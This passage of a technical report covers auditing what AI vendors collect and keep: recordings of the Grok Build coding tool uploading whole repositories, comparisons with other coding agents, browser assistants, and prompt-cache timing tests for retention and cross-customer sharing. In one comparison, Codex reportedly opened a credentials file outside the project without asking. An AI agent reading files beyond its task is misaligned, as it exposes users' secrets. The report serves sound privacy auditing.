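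Böttger, Khouja and colleagues (2026), in *From Third-Party to First-Party*, used a broader count that includes sites where tracking code stores its identifier in the site's own cookies. They found signs of first-party or server-side tracking on over 54% of the sites they analysed. They assume that a server processes the identifiers for tracking, but acknowledge that they can't verify this from their recordings.

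Some transfers leave no trace in the browser. Meta, TikTok and, more recently, OpenAI offer services that let a business report customers' actions, such as purchases, directly from its own server. Jazlan and colleagues did not try to detect Google's equivalent, because it needs no code in the browser. An auditor could still make a purchase from one of two matched accounts and compare the advertisements the two accounts then receive, but could not record the transfer itself.

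## Auditing the software that AI vendors run on the customer's machine

AI vendors do most of their processing on servers, but many also supply programs that customers install, such as coding tools and browser extensions. An auditor can record what these programs send, much as they would with a consent banner. In the best-documented example, from July 2026, a researcher showed that Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI (which also calls itself SpaceXAI), was uploading customers' entire code repositories.

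### What xAI had declared

Grok Build runs in a terminal, where it reads and edits a developer's files using a model on xAI's servers. xAI's *Enterprise Deployments* describes the data flow for companies, and a copy dated 16 June 2026 divides a session into six phases. The program assembles the prompt and file contents and sends them over an encrypted connection to a proxy server, which forwards them to the model. Tools run on the customer's machine, the reply returns over the same connection, and the session ends. None of the phases includes uploading a repository.

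The page also lists the servers the program contacts. It describes `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com` as the server for model requests and settings. It lists `storage.googleapis.com`, Google's cloud storage, only as a backup source for downloading the program.

xAI wrote this page for enterprise customers, so it may not describe consumer accounts fully. It is still specific enough to compare with a recording. A repository upload would be missing from the six phases, and customer data sent straight to Google's storage would contradict the list of servers.

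### The recordings

*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), by a researcher who uses the name cereblab, describes tests of version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. The researcher routed the program's traffic through mitmproxy, a free intercepting proxy, and added the proxy's certificate authority to the Mac's trusted list. Grok Build did not use certificate pinning, so this setup was enough to read its requests. A script logged each request's destination, size and response code, and saved the bodies of requests to xAI.

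Every file in the test repository contained a canary. The `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, held a fake key and a fake database password. When Grok Build read the files, it sent both fake secrets word for word in a 48,070-byte request to the model. It also included them in a session archive that it prepared for a separate storage address.

Any hosted coding tool has to send the model the files it works on, so the request to the model was not surprising. The researcher objected that the program had not masked the secrets and had also sent them to storage. Gergely, in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, describes the secrets as sent unencrypted. The recording doesn't support that, because the program used an encrypted connection that the researcher could read only through the proxy. The traffic doesn't show whether xAI encrypted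 the files in storage.

The main test used a real codebase. The researcher planted a canary in a file called `never_read_canary.txt` and gave Grok Build this prompt: "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build still sent a 152,102-byte request to the storage address, and the server returned code 200, which means success.

The body of that request was a git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history. The researcher ran `git clone` on the captured bundle and recovered 47 files and four commits, including the unread file with its canary intact. The same test on an unrelated repository produced a 31,743-byte bundle, from which the researcher recovered a different canary.

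The prompt went to the model, but separate code in the client made the upload, so some readers were wrong to take this as a model disobeying an instruction. The instruction served as a control because it removed the ordinary reason for a file to leave the machine. In another run with a similar prompt, the canary from an unread file did not appear in any request to the model, so the storage channel was carrying the unread files.

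In a further run, the researcher measured the volume of data on both channels, using a 12 GB repository filled with random data, which can't be compressed. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB (about 5.48 GB), in 73 pieces of about 75 MB and a few smaller ones. The model channel carried 192 KB in five requests. The storage channel carried roughly 27,800 times as much data as the model channel, so the model could not have read the files that were leaving the machine.

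The storage uploads also continued after the account reached its free usage limit and the server began refusing model requests. The server accepted all 82 uploads, but the researcher stopped recording while more were under way, so the test doesn't show that all 12 GB would have arrived. Axios compared the 5.1 GB with the 192 KB that "the coding task required", but the researcher had not saved the prompt for that session, and the agent never read the files.

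Most of the saved evidence concerns `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, a server that xAI had declared. A company whose firewall allowed only declared servers would therefore still have let the program upload its repositories. With a repository of about 3 GB, the researcher saw the program send data directly to `storage.googleapis.com`, which would contradict xAI's list of servers, but the researcher later overwrote that log. The name of the Google storage area, `grok-code-session-traces`, still appears in the program's code and in a file the program had prepared for upload.

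### A retracted conclusion and the limits of the evidence

At first the researcher concluded that the large uploads failed and that the program deleted them locally. The researcher based this on nettop, a Mac tool that reports network traffic by process, which showed less than 1 MB leaving the Grok process.

The reading missed the uploads because a separate process coordinated them and some went to Google's addresses without passing through xAI's server. An auditor who watches only one process or one destination can therefore record almost none of the gigabytes leaving the machine.

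Grok Build placed files in a local upload queue, which emptied both when the program uploaded a file and when it discarded one. In an early draft, the researcher treated the emptying of the queue as evidence of an upload, but also abandoned this argument, since only the requests recorded at the proxy could show which had happened.

In a comment under cereblab's report, a user called wetlink reported similar behaviour on a second Mac with an identical copy of the program. The program's local log listed 339 times it had queued a snapshot of a codebase, including one session where the "repository" was the user's whole home directory. These entries show that the program prepared uploads, but they are weaker evidence of an upload than a recorded request.

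The researcher published a list of the tests' limits. The tests did not show that xAI trained on the code. They also did not establish whether the program would mask keys in a recognised commercial format, because the fake secrets did not look like real ones. The researcher had looked for a disclosure only in the installation script and introductory documentation, and had not tried every combination of account and settings.

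The tests also did not establish whether Grok Build uploaded files that a developer had told git to ignore. The Hacker News reports that an ignored file stayed out of the bundle if nobody had ever committed it, which follows from how git bundles work. But the program also contained code for packing a codebase into an ordinary archive, and nobody had tested what went into such archives. The captured bundle held 47 files, while the researcher elsewhere described the same codebase as having 298 and did not explain the difference. Uncommitted files might account for it.

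### xAI's response

On 13 July the uploads stopped because xAI had changed a setting on its own servers. The researcher was still running version 0.2.93, and The Hacker News reports that six new tests produced no storage requests. The settings that the client fetched from the server now included `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and another developer found the same value on his account.

Saving a hash of the vendor's code is not enough here, because the hash would have been the same on both days. For a program that takes instructions from a server, the auditor also has to save the settings the server sent during each run. A later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code, so xAI could have switched it on again in the same way.

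The company said it never retained code or session records for teams with zero data retention (ZDR). It said other users could run the `/privacy` command to turn retention off and delete data already uploaded. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promised to delete all user data uploaded until then. On 15 July the company published the program's source code. Its announcement, quoted in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026), acknowledged that the early beta had retained data by default, and added, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected."

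Whether that sentence conflicts with the recordings depends on which setting "disabled" refers to. Grok Build users could encounter at least five.

| Setting | What it controls | Evidence from the client |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" in the user's account | Training use | With it off, the program still uploaded a whole repository |
| `/privacy` command | Retention of coding data | cereblab found that it did not block what the program sends |
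| `disable_codebase_upload` in a local settings file | Repository uploads | wetlink tried to force uploads on, and the program still skipped them |
| `trace_upload` and related local settings | Uploads of session records, which can contain files the agent has read | wetlink's logs showed these uploads disabled |
| ZDR for a team | Retention | The recordings used consumer accounts and did not test it |

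The recovered bundle came from a run with "Improve the model" off, during which the server's settings still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`. xAI's statement and the recording can both be true if xAI meant the local upload settings, because the researcher had declined training but had not disabled uploads. Wetlink's tests support that reading, though they come from one user.

Such a test can easily go wrong. Wetlink first reported that the program ignored two of the local settings, then withdrew the claim after noticing that other variables left on the machine had overridden those settings.

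If xAI meant that the program uploaded nothing once a user had switched off "Improve the model", the recording contradicts it. Musk's broader assurance, quoted by Gergely, that "your privacy settings are always respected" isn't clearly false, because "Improve the model" concerned training and the researcher had no evidence of training. The stronger criticism is that a developer had to know that Grok Build uploaded repositories before looking for the setting that stopped it, and the researcher found no mention of the upload in the introductory documentation.

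No outsider could confirm the deletion. The recordings show data arriving at xAI's server, and xAI's promise to delete the data is good evidence that the company had kept some. But xAI owns the storage area, and the program gave customers no way to list or retrieve their bundles. Even if a customer could see that the original bundle was gone, they could not check for backups, any copies employees had made, or data derived from the bundle.

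The announcement also left the timing of the deletion unclear, since its wording changed from "all retained data deleted" to "we are deleting all coding data". A canary from an old upload could show that the promise was broken if it surfaced later and had no other source, but its absence would be little evidence that the data had been deleted.

The published code gives outsiders firmer evidence to examine. Willison found 844,530 lines of Rust code, including remnants of the code for uploading to Google's storage. One function that had uploaded session records now returned a fixed error. However, the company released the code as a single commit, so the repository contains no history of how the uploads worked or when they began. Reading the code also doesn't establish what an already compiled copy does, so a cautious customer would have to build the program from the published code or record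 the installed copy's network traffic.

According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), a list of changes from 4 September, the program still uploads session records at the end of each turn. When a script runs the program for a single task, the program can take about 150 seconds on exit to finish these uploads, so an auditor who stops recording as soon as the answer appears could miss them. The list doesn't specify what the records contain, so it is not evidence that repository uploads had resumed.

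xAI's declarations have improved since July. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), the company added a section on Grok Build to its security documentation on 28 July. The current text, SpaceXSI's *Security*, mentions a screen that asks users to allow retention for improving the product and model. But the version of *Enterprise Deployments* that xAI updated on 10 August had the same six phases as before and still described Google's storage only as a source of downloads.

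### The same test on other coding tools

The researcher ran a smaller comparison with three rivals. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but a usage limit interrupted its test on a realistic task.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) reports no canary or bundle in nine further runs, three for each tool. The site is machine-run and tested only one prompt on one computer, so the result is tentative and needs repeating. Three runs could also miss an upload that happens only occasionally or depends on the account type or a server setting.

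An earlier study, Pye's *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, covered more tools and recorded more of their behaviour. Pye tested seven tools between July and September 2025. The study came from Chaser Systems, which sells firewalls and so has an interest in showing that companies need to control outgoing traffic.

Pye gave each tool the same small Python game and the same series of tasks, such as adding a leaderboard and committing the result. Where the tool allowed it, he ran the series with telemetry (reports about how people use the program) off, on, and on but blocked at the network. He noticed early on that some parts of these programs ignored the computer's proxy settings, so he ran each tool in an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was through the proxy. This setup also protects against the mistake that produced the retracted Grok conclusion.

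GitHub Copilot showed the clearest mismatch between a setting and the traffic. With telemetry set to "off" in the VS Code editor, Copilot still contacted three telemetry servers. Six requests to two of them had empty bodies, but their headers carried version details and an installation identifier. The setting did not seem to affect requests to the third, a Microsoft server. The editor Zed also sent one telemetry request when Pye switched telemetry off during its introductory screens, but it may have sent the request before he did so.

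Cursor, a code editor now under the same ownership as Grok, is the closest comparison to the Grok case. Pye turned on Privacy Mode and recorded the editor uploading files to Cursor's servers, first in full and then only the changes. Privacy Mode mainly concerned the use of data for model training, and he saw the same uploads with data sharing on.

Gergely says Cursor handles code better than Grok Build because it indexes code locally and sends the server only numerical representations of it. Pye's recording doesn't fit that description, at least for the version he tested a year earlier. But he did not report whether Cursor uploaded every file or any git history, and the traffic he recorded could not show whether Cursor stored what it received. cereblab found Grok Build unusual only in comparison with three rivals, and Cursor was not one of them.

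The amount of telemetry varied widely. Claude Code sent nearly a thousand telemetry requests in its default configuration, totaling 2.4 MB, while JetBrains' Junie sent six in a half-hour run. All the tools kept working when their telemetry servers were blocked, but blocking made Gemini CLI attempt over a hundred more requests, with about 150 times as much telemetry data, probably because it kept retrying. An auditor who blocks a server and counts attempted traffic could therefore greatly overestimate what the program normally sends.

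Pye also asked each agent to list the contents of a credentials file outside the project. Codex opened the file without asking, most of the others asked for approval or only gave a warning, and Gemini CLI and Copilot refused. Most of the tools repeated earlier prompts and tool results in each request, so the contents of a file opened once could be sent off the machine many times.

These results apply to particular versions of the software. Pye found that Codex contacted only `api.openai.com` and the servers its tasks required. A year later, The Stochastic Parrot recorded Codex sending about 400 KB of usage measurements to a different OpenAI server. If that recording is right, an auditor who relied on the 2025 list of servers would have missed this traffic.

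### Browser assistants, custom GPTs and chatbot sites

A browser assistant is an extension that answers questions about the page on screen, so it can see whatever the user sees, including pages behind a login. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria and colleagues recorded the traffic of ten popular assistants. Most relied on models on the vendor's servers, and some contacted those servers without a request from the user. They often sent the page's full code and sometimes the text the user had typed into a form. Some also shared prompts or identifiers with outside companies such as Google Analytics.

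The researchers found that collection continued on pages with health information and on forms that asked for a social security number. They also asked questions to test whether the assistants had inferred a user's age, gender, income or interests. The answers are less direct evidence than the recorded traffic, because a model can infer these details from the current conversation without a stored profile.

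Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure, are harder to audit. Many can use "Actions", which connect them to other companies' services. OpenAI's server, not the user's browser, sends the data to those services, so an intercepting proxy on the user's machine cannot capture the request.

*Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (Jaff et al., 2024) instead analysed the published specifications of these Actions, which list the data each one requests, and compared them with the developers' privacy policies. The policies clearly disclosed the data collected for only 5.8% of Actions. Some Actions requested passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. When several Actions operated in the same GPT, one of them could be exposed to up to 9.5 times more data than it would be alone.

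This study compares two kinds of declaration without observing any data transfers. A specification can include a field for a password that no user ever provides. To observe a transfer, an auditor could build a GPT with an Action that points to a server the auditor controls, then record what arrives. That would show what OpenAI sends to such a service, but not what other developers do with the data they receive.

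A chatbot's website is easier to audit, because its code runs in the browser like any other page's. Top Class Actions (2026) reports a lawsuit, filed in California on 14 May, alleging that X.AI shared Grok users' data and conversations with third parties without consent. An auditor could test part of this claim by planting canaries in conversations, though the browser's traffic would not reveal transfers between servers.

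### After the server accepts the request

In the Grok case, the success code proved that xAI's server had accepted the bundle. Until xAI confirmed that it had retained data, storage could only be inferred from the names in the program and the addresses in its upload files. The recordings did not show who opened the files or how long xAI kept them.

Training settings are especially hard to check from the client because the provider needs the same text to answer the request whether training is on or off. Pye switched on the option that lets OpenAI train on Codex conversations and saw no change in the traffic. Seeing the same requests under both settings doesn't show whether the provider obeys the setting.

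Retention settings have the same problem. xAI says that requests from ZDR customers go through a separate internal service that skips logging, but this routing happens behind the server that the client contacts. SpaceXSI also adds an `x-zero-data-retention` header, set to "true" or "false", to every API response. The provider's server writes this header, so "true" shows only how the provider has classified the account, although "false" would alert a customer with a ZDR contract to a problem with the account or the service.

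## Testing what a hosted AI API stores and for how long

A retention header is only the provider's own statement. To test storage itself, an auditor has to find an effect of the stored data that is visible from outside, such as a faster reply, a returned file or a visit to a planted link. Some storage has no such effect, and a short proof shows why no outside test can detect it, however many requests the auditor sends.

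### Two providers that look the same

Suppose Provider A deletes every prompt after answering it. Provider B runs the same model on the same hardware, but also copies each prompt to a disk in another building, where nobody ever reads it. Assume that for any sequence of requests, everything the auditor can record, including answers, timings, headers and bills, has the same probability distribution for both providers.

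1. The auditor sends a first request. The reply has the same distribution from A and B.
2. The auditor chooses the second request, perhaps in light of the first reply. The same rule makes the choice in both cases, so the first two requests and replies together also have the same distribution.
3. By repeating step 2, the auditor builds a complete record *T*. For every possible record *t*, P_A(*T* = *t*) = P_B(*T* = *t*).
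4. A test is a rule that accuses the provider with some probability φ(*t*) after seeing the record *t*.

The test's power is the probability that it accuses B, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it accuses A:

power = Σ φ(*t*) P_B(*t*) = Σ φ(*t*) P_A(*t*) = false-positive rate

A test that wrongly accuses 5% of honest providers therefore catches only 5% of those that secretly copy data. The auditor could do just as well by ignoring the replies and accusing 5% of providers at random. Sending more requests doesn't help, because step 3 holds for any number of requests.

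The assumption is strict, since copying takes some work and might slow the replies slightly. If the two distributions differ, a test's power can exceed its false-positive rate by at most δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any set of records. With δ = 0.01, a test with a 5% false-positive rate has at most 6% power. A small difference in each reply can add up over many requests, so sending more requests helps if there is a real difference. But a provider that wanted to hide its copies could make them after sending the reply.

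### Defining and proving deletion

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion through a similar comparison. In the "real" run, a user sends data to a company and later asks the company to delete it. In the "ideal" run, the user sends nothing. The company complies if its memory and everyone else's records end up nearly the same in both runs.

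Let *S* be the company's memory and *V* the record held by the rest of the world, with subscripts for the real and ideal runs. The definition requires that, for every test *D*,

|Pr[*D*(*S*_real, *V*_real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*S*_ideal, *V*_ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ),

where λ is a security parameter and ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ.

An outside auditor can see *V* but not *S*. The definition covers tests that use only *V*, so the company fails it if the auditor can tell from *V* that the user once sent the data. If the auditor can't tell, *S* may still contain a complete copy of the data. Outside tests can therefore disprove a claim of deletion but can't prove it.

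Garg and colleagues assume an honest company that wants to know whether its own systems delete data properly. They don't try to help a company prove deletion to a user, which they say is impossible in general because a dishonest company could always keep a secret copy.

Their definition is also stricter than what AI providers usually promise. If a company stores files side by side and erases one, the gap may reveal the file's size, which counts as a trace. The company must also erase data derived from the deleted data. A provider that logged only the time and length of a request would not meet this definition but could still keep a zero data retention (ZDR) promise that covers only prompts and replies. An auditor should therefore test the provider's own promise.

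Even honest companies often get deletion wrong. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, argue that deletion was not treated as a basic operation for much of computing's history. They report that regulators issue a GDPR penalty over the right to be forgotten about once every nine days. Outside tests are more likely to catch these mistakes than to catch deliberate concealment, because a company that doesn't know it kept data has no reason to hide the effects.

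Cryptographers have looked for ways to prove deletion to a user who distrusts the server. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that this is difficult because copying ordinary digital information is undetectable. One workaround is to assume that the server's memory is limited. If a device can hold exactly one gigabyte, a user can send it a gigabyte of random data and ask for all of it back, and the device can return it only if it has overwritten what it held before. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes this kind of guarantee as a limited form of deletion. Assuming limited memory may be reasonable for a small sensor but not for a cloud company that can add disks.

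The other way is to encode the data in quantum states, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. To produce a valid deletion certificate, the server has to make a measurement that destroys the information it would need to recover the message. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) addresses the number of qubits this requires. Earlier schemes with the strongest standard guarantee, which holds even if the server later gains unlimited computing power, need a number of qubits proportional to *n*λ for a message of *n* bits. With λ = 128, a one-kilobyte prompt would take on the order of a million qubits.

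A hosted model's server also has to process the prompt, and it can copy any text it can read. The 2022 paper addresses this problem with a form of encryption that would let a quantum server compute on data without decrypting it and later prove that it had deleted the data. Today's AI APIs accept ordinary text over ordinary connections, so their customers can't use any of these quantum methods.

### Effects that reach the auditor

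The proof about Providers A and B does not apply if the stored data changes anything the auditor can record. A cached prompt can make a later reply faster. A storage feature can return a file after the provider should have deleted it. Someone who reads a stored prompt may open a link in it, and a model trained on the prompt may repeat its text. Auditors can also look for evidence from inside the provider, for example through data access requests or court-ordered retention.

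The best-developed storage test measures how quickly the API responds. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes intermediate results for each one. In most chat models, the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a prompt cache can save the results for a prompt's opening and reuse them for any later prompt that starts with the same text.

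### The prompt-cache audit

Gu, Li and colleagues used this effect to test 17 API providers in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). Their null hypothesis was that the API stores nothing about one user's prompt that affects how quickly a second user gets the first token of a reply. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence of storage, although the stored data may be only the intermediate results.

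Each test prompt consisted of 5,000 random upper- and lower-case letters separated by spaces, which is 5,000 tokens in common models. The chance that two prompts share their first 15 letters is 52⁻¹⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, so a cached copy of a long opening could only come from the researchers' own earlier request. They limited each reply to one token so that the total response time was the time to the first token.

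They collected timings in two ways:

- **Miss procedure.** Send a new random prompt and record the response time.
- **Hit procedure.** Send a random prompt from a first account between one and 25 times. Then send a prompt with the same opening from a second account and record only that response time.

The researchers collected 250 timings from each procedure and mixed the two in random order so that a busy period on the server would affect both.

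The tests had four levels. The first sent the identical prompt again from the same account. The other three kept the first 4,750 letters of the prompt and changed the last 250 (5%). The second level used one account, the third used two accounts in the same organisation, and the fourth used two accounts in different organisations. If the researchers found no caching in a provider's API at the first level, they stopped there. For providers without organisation accounts, they skipped the third level and used two users for the fourth.

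### How large the difference had to be

To compare the timings, Gu and colleagues used the one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each procedure, let *F*(*t*) be the fraction of replies that had arrived by time *t*. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves in the direction that caching predicts:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*)]

The researchers set the significance threshold at 10⁻⁸, so a single test of a provider that cached nothing would produce a false accusation at most once in 100 million times. With *n* timings from one procedure and *m* from the other, the p-value is approximately

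p ≈ exp(−2*D*² × *nm*/(*n* + *m*)).

With 250 of each, *nm*/(*n* + *m*) is 125, so p ≈ exp(−250*D*²). Setting this equal to 10⁻⁸ gives

*D* = √(ln 10⁸ / 250) = √(18.42 / 250) ≈ 0.27.

Each timing moves a curve by 1/250, and the smallest gap that passes in an exact calculation is 68/250, or 0.272. If half of the new prompts had received a reply within 100 milliseconds, about 77% of the repeated prompts would need to have received one in that time for the gap to pass.

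The actual threshold was often stricter. At the last three levels, the researchers tried one, five and 25 preparatory requests. This gave them three chances to find caching, so they divided the threshold by three. When they could use both their own timings and server-reported ones, they also halved it. With both corrections, the gap had to reach 0.284.

One result was borderline. In the first test of an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search, the researchers' own timings gave a p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁹. That is below 10⁻⁸ but above the corrected threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁹, yet the paper describes the results from all the available timing methods as significant. The conclusion doesn't depend on this result, because the server's timings gave a significant one and the later test across organisations gave a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹.

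The required gap also limits which caches the test can detect. If only one attempt in five reaches a cached copy, the expected gap is at most about 0.2, even if every cached reply is obviously faster. In one published run, Gu and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's embedding model 25 times. Six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds, while most of the others took 76 to 127. The first fast reply came on the tenth attempt. They suspect that the API sent requests at random to several servers with separate caches, which would explain why they needed 25 preparatory requests to detect this cache.

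The numbers in that model's fast replies also differed from those in its ordinary replies by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 each. An auditor could use this difference as a second sign of caching, and it would remain even if the provider made all replies equally slow.

### What the cache audit found

The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared at least one model's cache across customers. The table gives some of the results.

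| API tested | Widest sharing detected | p-value at that level | p-values across organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 | Between customers | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | As left |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 | Between customers | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | As left |
| OpenAI, embedding model | Between customers | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | As left |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Within one organisation | 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.24 to 0.87 |
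| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Within one organisation | 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.20 to 0.94 |
| DeepSeek, chat model | None | 0.75 (one account) | Not tested |

The Replicate figure is the smallest possible p-value for samples of this size, which means every timing from the hit procedure was faster than every timing from the miss procedure. The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched the companies' documentation, which said that users shared caches only within an organisation. This is good evidence that the test can find the correct boundary.

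A shared cache lets one customer learn something about another's prompts. If a prompt gets an unusually quick reply, someone has probably sent one with the same opening recently. The researchers also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and each attempt added the guessed prompt to the cache, which spoiled any repeat measurement.

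Gu and colleagues reported the results to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

A positive result shows that the provider kept something derived from the prompt long enough to speed up a later request. It doesn't show that the provider wrote the readable text to disk or that a person saw it. If the second account belongs to another organisation, the result also refutes any claim that the provider keeps customers' caches separate.

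A negative result is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek openly cached prompts, and its replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so the researchers knew they were getting hits. Their timing test still failed to detect the caching. A provider could also hide a cache by delaying fast replies, which Gu and colleagues suggest as a privacy measure. The provider would still save computing time, but the auditor's timings would look like those of a provider with no cache.

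### Testing how long a cache lasts

Providers now publish cache lifetimes, and some include an upper limit that a customer could test. Microsoft says its in-memory caches for OpenAI models usually disappear after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour of last use. OpenAI lets customers of its newer models choose a minimum lifetime, with an overall maximum of 24 hours. Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* gives a 24-hour lifetime for data that Gemini models cache in memory.

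Other descriptions are too vague to refute. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that cache entries last at least five minutes or one hour, and that the company then deletes them "promptly, though not immediately". DeepSeek says it clears unused entries from its disk cache "usually within a few hours to a few days".

| Service | Minimum lifetime | Maximum lifetime | Could a late cache hit refute it? |
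|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 30 minutes or 12 hours | 24 hours | Yes, after 24 hours |
| OpenAI, earlier models with in-memory caching | None | 1 hour | Yes, after an hour |
| Microsoft, in-memory caching | None | 1 hour after last use | Yes, after an hour |
| Google, Gemini models | None | 24 hours | Yes, after 24 hours |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour | No exact limit | No |
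| DeepSeek | None | No exact limit | No |

To test Microsoft's one-hour limit, an auditor could adapt the 2024 method as follows:

1. Generate 1,500 random prompts of 5,000 letters and divide them into six groups of 250.
2. Send each prompt once.
3. Send it again after its group's assigned delay of 5, 30, 50, 70, 90 or 120 minutes. At about the same time, send a new random prompt as a control.
4. Record both response times and any count of cached tokens, then discard both prompts.
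5. Compare the repeated prompts with the new ones separately for each delay.

The test would use about 22.5 million tokens. With the 10⁻⁸ threshold divided by six to account for the six delays, the gap between the curves would have to be about 0.28.

The auditor must repeat each prompt only once, because using a cached entry can extend its life. If the auditor sent the same prompt every ten minutes for three hours, the prompt might still be in the cache at the end even if the vendor complied with the one-hour limit.

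If the 70-minute group is clearly faster than its controls, and the auditor has confirmed that nothing, such as an automatic retry, sent the prompts again in the meantime, then Microsoft's limit is false for the tested model and settings. The settings matter because Microsoft also offers extended caching for up to 24 hours.

If the repeated prompts are faster at 5, 30 and 50 minutes but not at 70, the result is consistent with the limit. But the provider may have stopped using the old entries without deleting them, and the data could remain on the machine until something overwrites it. If the repeated prompts are no faster even at five minutes, the test has failed to detect the cache and provides no evidence about its lifetime.

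Counts of cached tokens can reveal hits that are too small to see in the timings, but a count above zero might reflect a billing rule. OpenAI says that a cache's minimum lifetime determines whether a customer gets the lower price, and that this minimum doesn't guarantee the system reuses the stored results. A count of zero after 25 hours wouldn't show that the stored results were gone, either. If a repeated prompt was consistently fast despite a count of zero, that would suggest the provider was still using data it no longer reported.

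A late cache hit is also weak evidence that the provider still has the text itself. OpenAI says its prompt cache holds numerical results computed from the prompt rather than the tokens. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can hold prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and a cache test can't show whether the company deletes them on time.

An auditor can retest the boundary between customers more easily than how long caches last. Microsoft says it doesn't share caches between subscriptions, and DeepInfra, another of the seven providers from the 2024 audit, now describes its paid caching as limited to the customer's account. An auditor with two accounts could check both claims by repeating the fourth level of that audit. They should use only their own prompts, since OpenAI warns about "cache-hit probing", which means submitting likely prompts to find out what another user has sent.

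### Fetching conversations and files after deletion

Some API features store content so that customers can retrieve it. The auditor can store a canary, retrieve it once to confirm that storage worked, delete it or wait for its time limit to pass, and then try to retrieve it again. Several published time limits are precise enough to test this way.

| Stored item | Published limit | Observation that would contradict it |
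|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reply to a background request with longer storage off | About 10 minutes | The reply is still available after several hours |
| OpenAI, audio reply kept for a follow-up question | 1 hour | A later request can still use the audio after 2 hours |
| Anthropic, message thread | At most 1 hour after last use | The thread continues with its earlier content after 90 minutes |
| Anthropic, batch results | 29 days | The results are still available on day 31 |

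A returned canary is strong evidence that the provider stored it if the client didn't resend it, because a long random string is very unlikely to appear by chance. Client software often stores conversations locally and sends the whole history with each request, so the auditor should repeat the test from a clean machine and send only the thread's identifier and a new question.

If the API replies "not found", the customer has lost access to the item, but the provider may still have it. For example, OpenAI says in its documentation that it removes objects created with its Assistants API from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them. A request could therefore return "not found" both on day 2, while the object is still on the servers, and on day 31, after it has gone. An auditor could not tell from these replies when OpenAI removed the object.

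Many storage systems mark a record as deleted, stop showing it, and remove it in a later clean-up. Backups may follow a different schedule. An auditor can delete a record and request it again to check whether the API still returns it, but this test can't show whether the record has been removed from storage or backups.

The auditor should also look for data derived from the deleted item. If a customer uploads a file, builds a search index from it, and deletes the file, but a search still returns the canary, part of the file has survived in the index. That would violate Garg and colleagues' definition, which covers derived data, but it might not violate the provider's terms. OpenAI lists files and search indexes separately and keeps each until the customer deletes it, so the customer may have deleted only the file.

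Before testing under ZDR, the auditor has to confirm that it applies to the account. Anthropic rejects API calls made directly from a browser if the organisation has ZDR. If such a call succeeds from an account that should have ZDR, the provider has probably set up the account wrongly or failed to enforce its own rule. A rejection shows only that the server recognises the account's status, not what happens to its prompts. The auditor should also read any notices from the provider, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models by written notice.

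Providers disclose that they keep some content even under zero data retention (ZDR). For example, when a customer asks a Claude model to return data in a fixed format, Anthropic caches the description of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use. The first request with a new format may take longer because the server has to process the description, so an auditor could use delayed timing tests here too, with a different random format for each delay. A speed advantage after 30 hours would contradict the 24-hour limit. A speed advantage after two hours would not indicate a breach of ZDR, because Anthropic discloses this exception.

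### Planted links and credentials

The tests so far work only if the API uses or returns the stored data. A planted link can sometimes reveal that someone has acted on the data outside the API. The auditor creates a web address that nobody else knows, puts it in a prompt, and watches the server it points to for requests. As with other canaries, each prompt needs its own address, which should contain a long random string.

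A planted credential works similarly. The auditor creates a real access key for an empty cloud account, gives the key no permissions, and turns on logging. The log then records any attempt to use the key, even though the key grants no access. Using a key is a more deliberate act than opening a link, since many programs open links automatically.

Automatic visits are the most common source of error. If the model has a tool for reading web pages, it may open the link while answering the prompt. The auditor's own chat program, email filter or security software might open it too. The auditor should switch off web tools, record all connections from the test machine, and create control links that never leave that machine. If someone or something visits the control links, the leak or scan is probably on the auditor's side.

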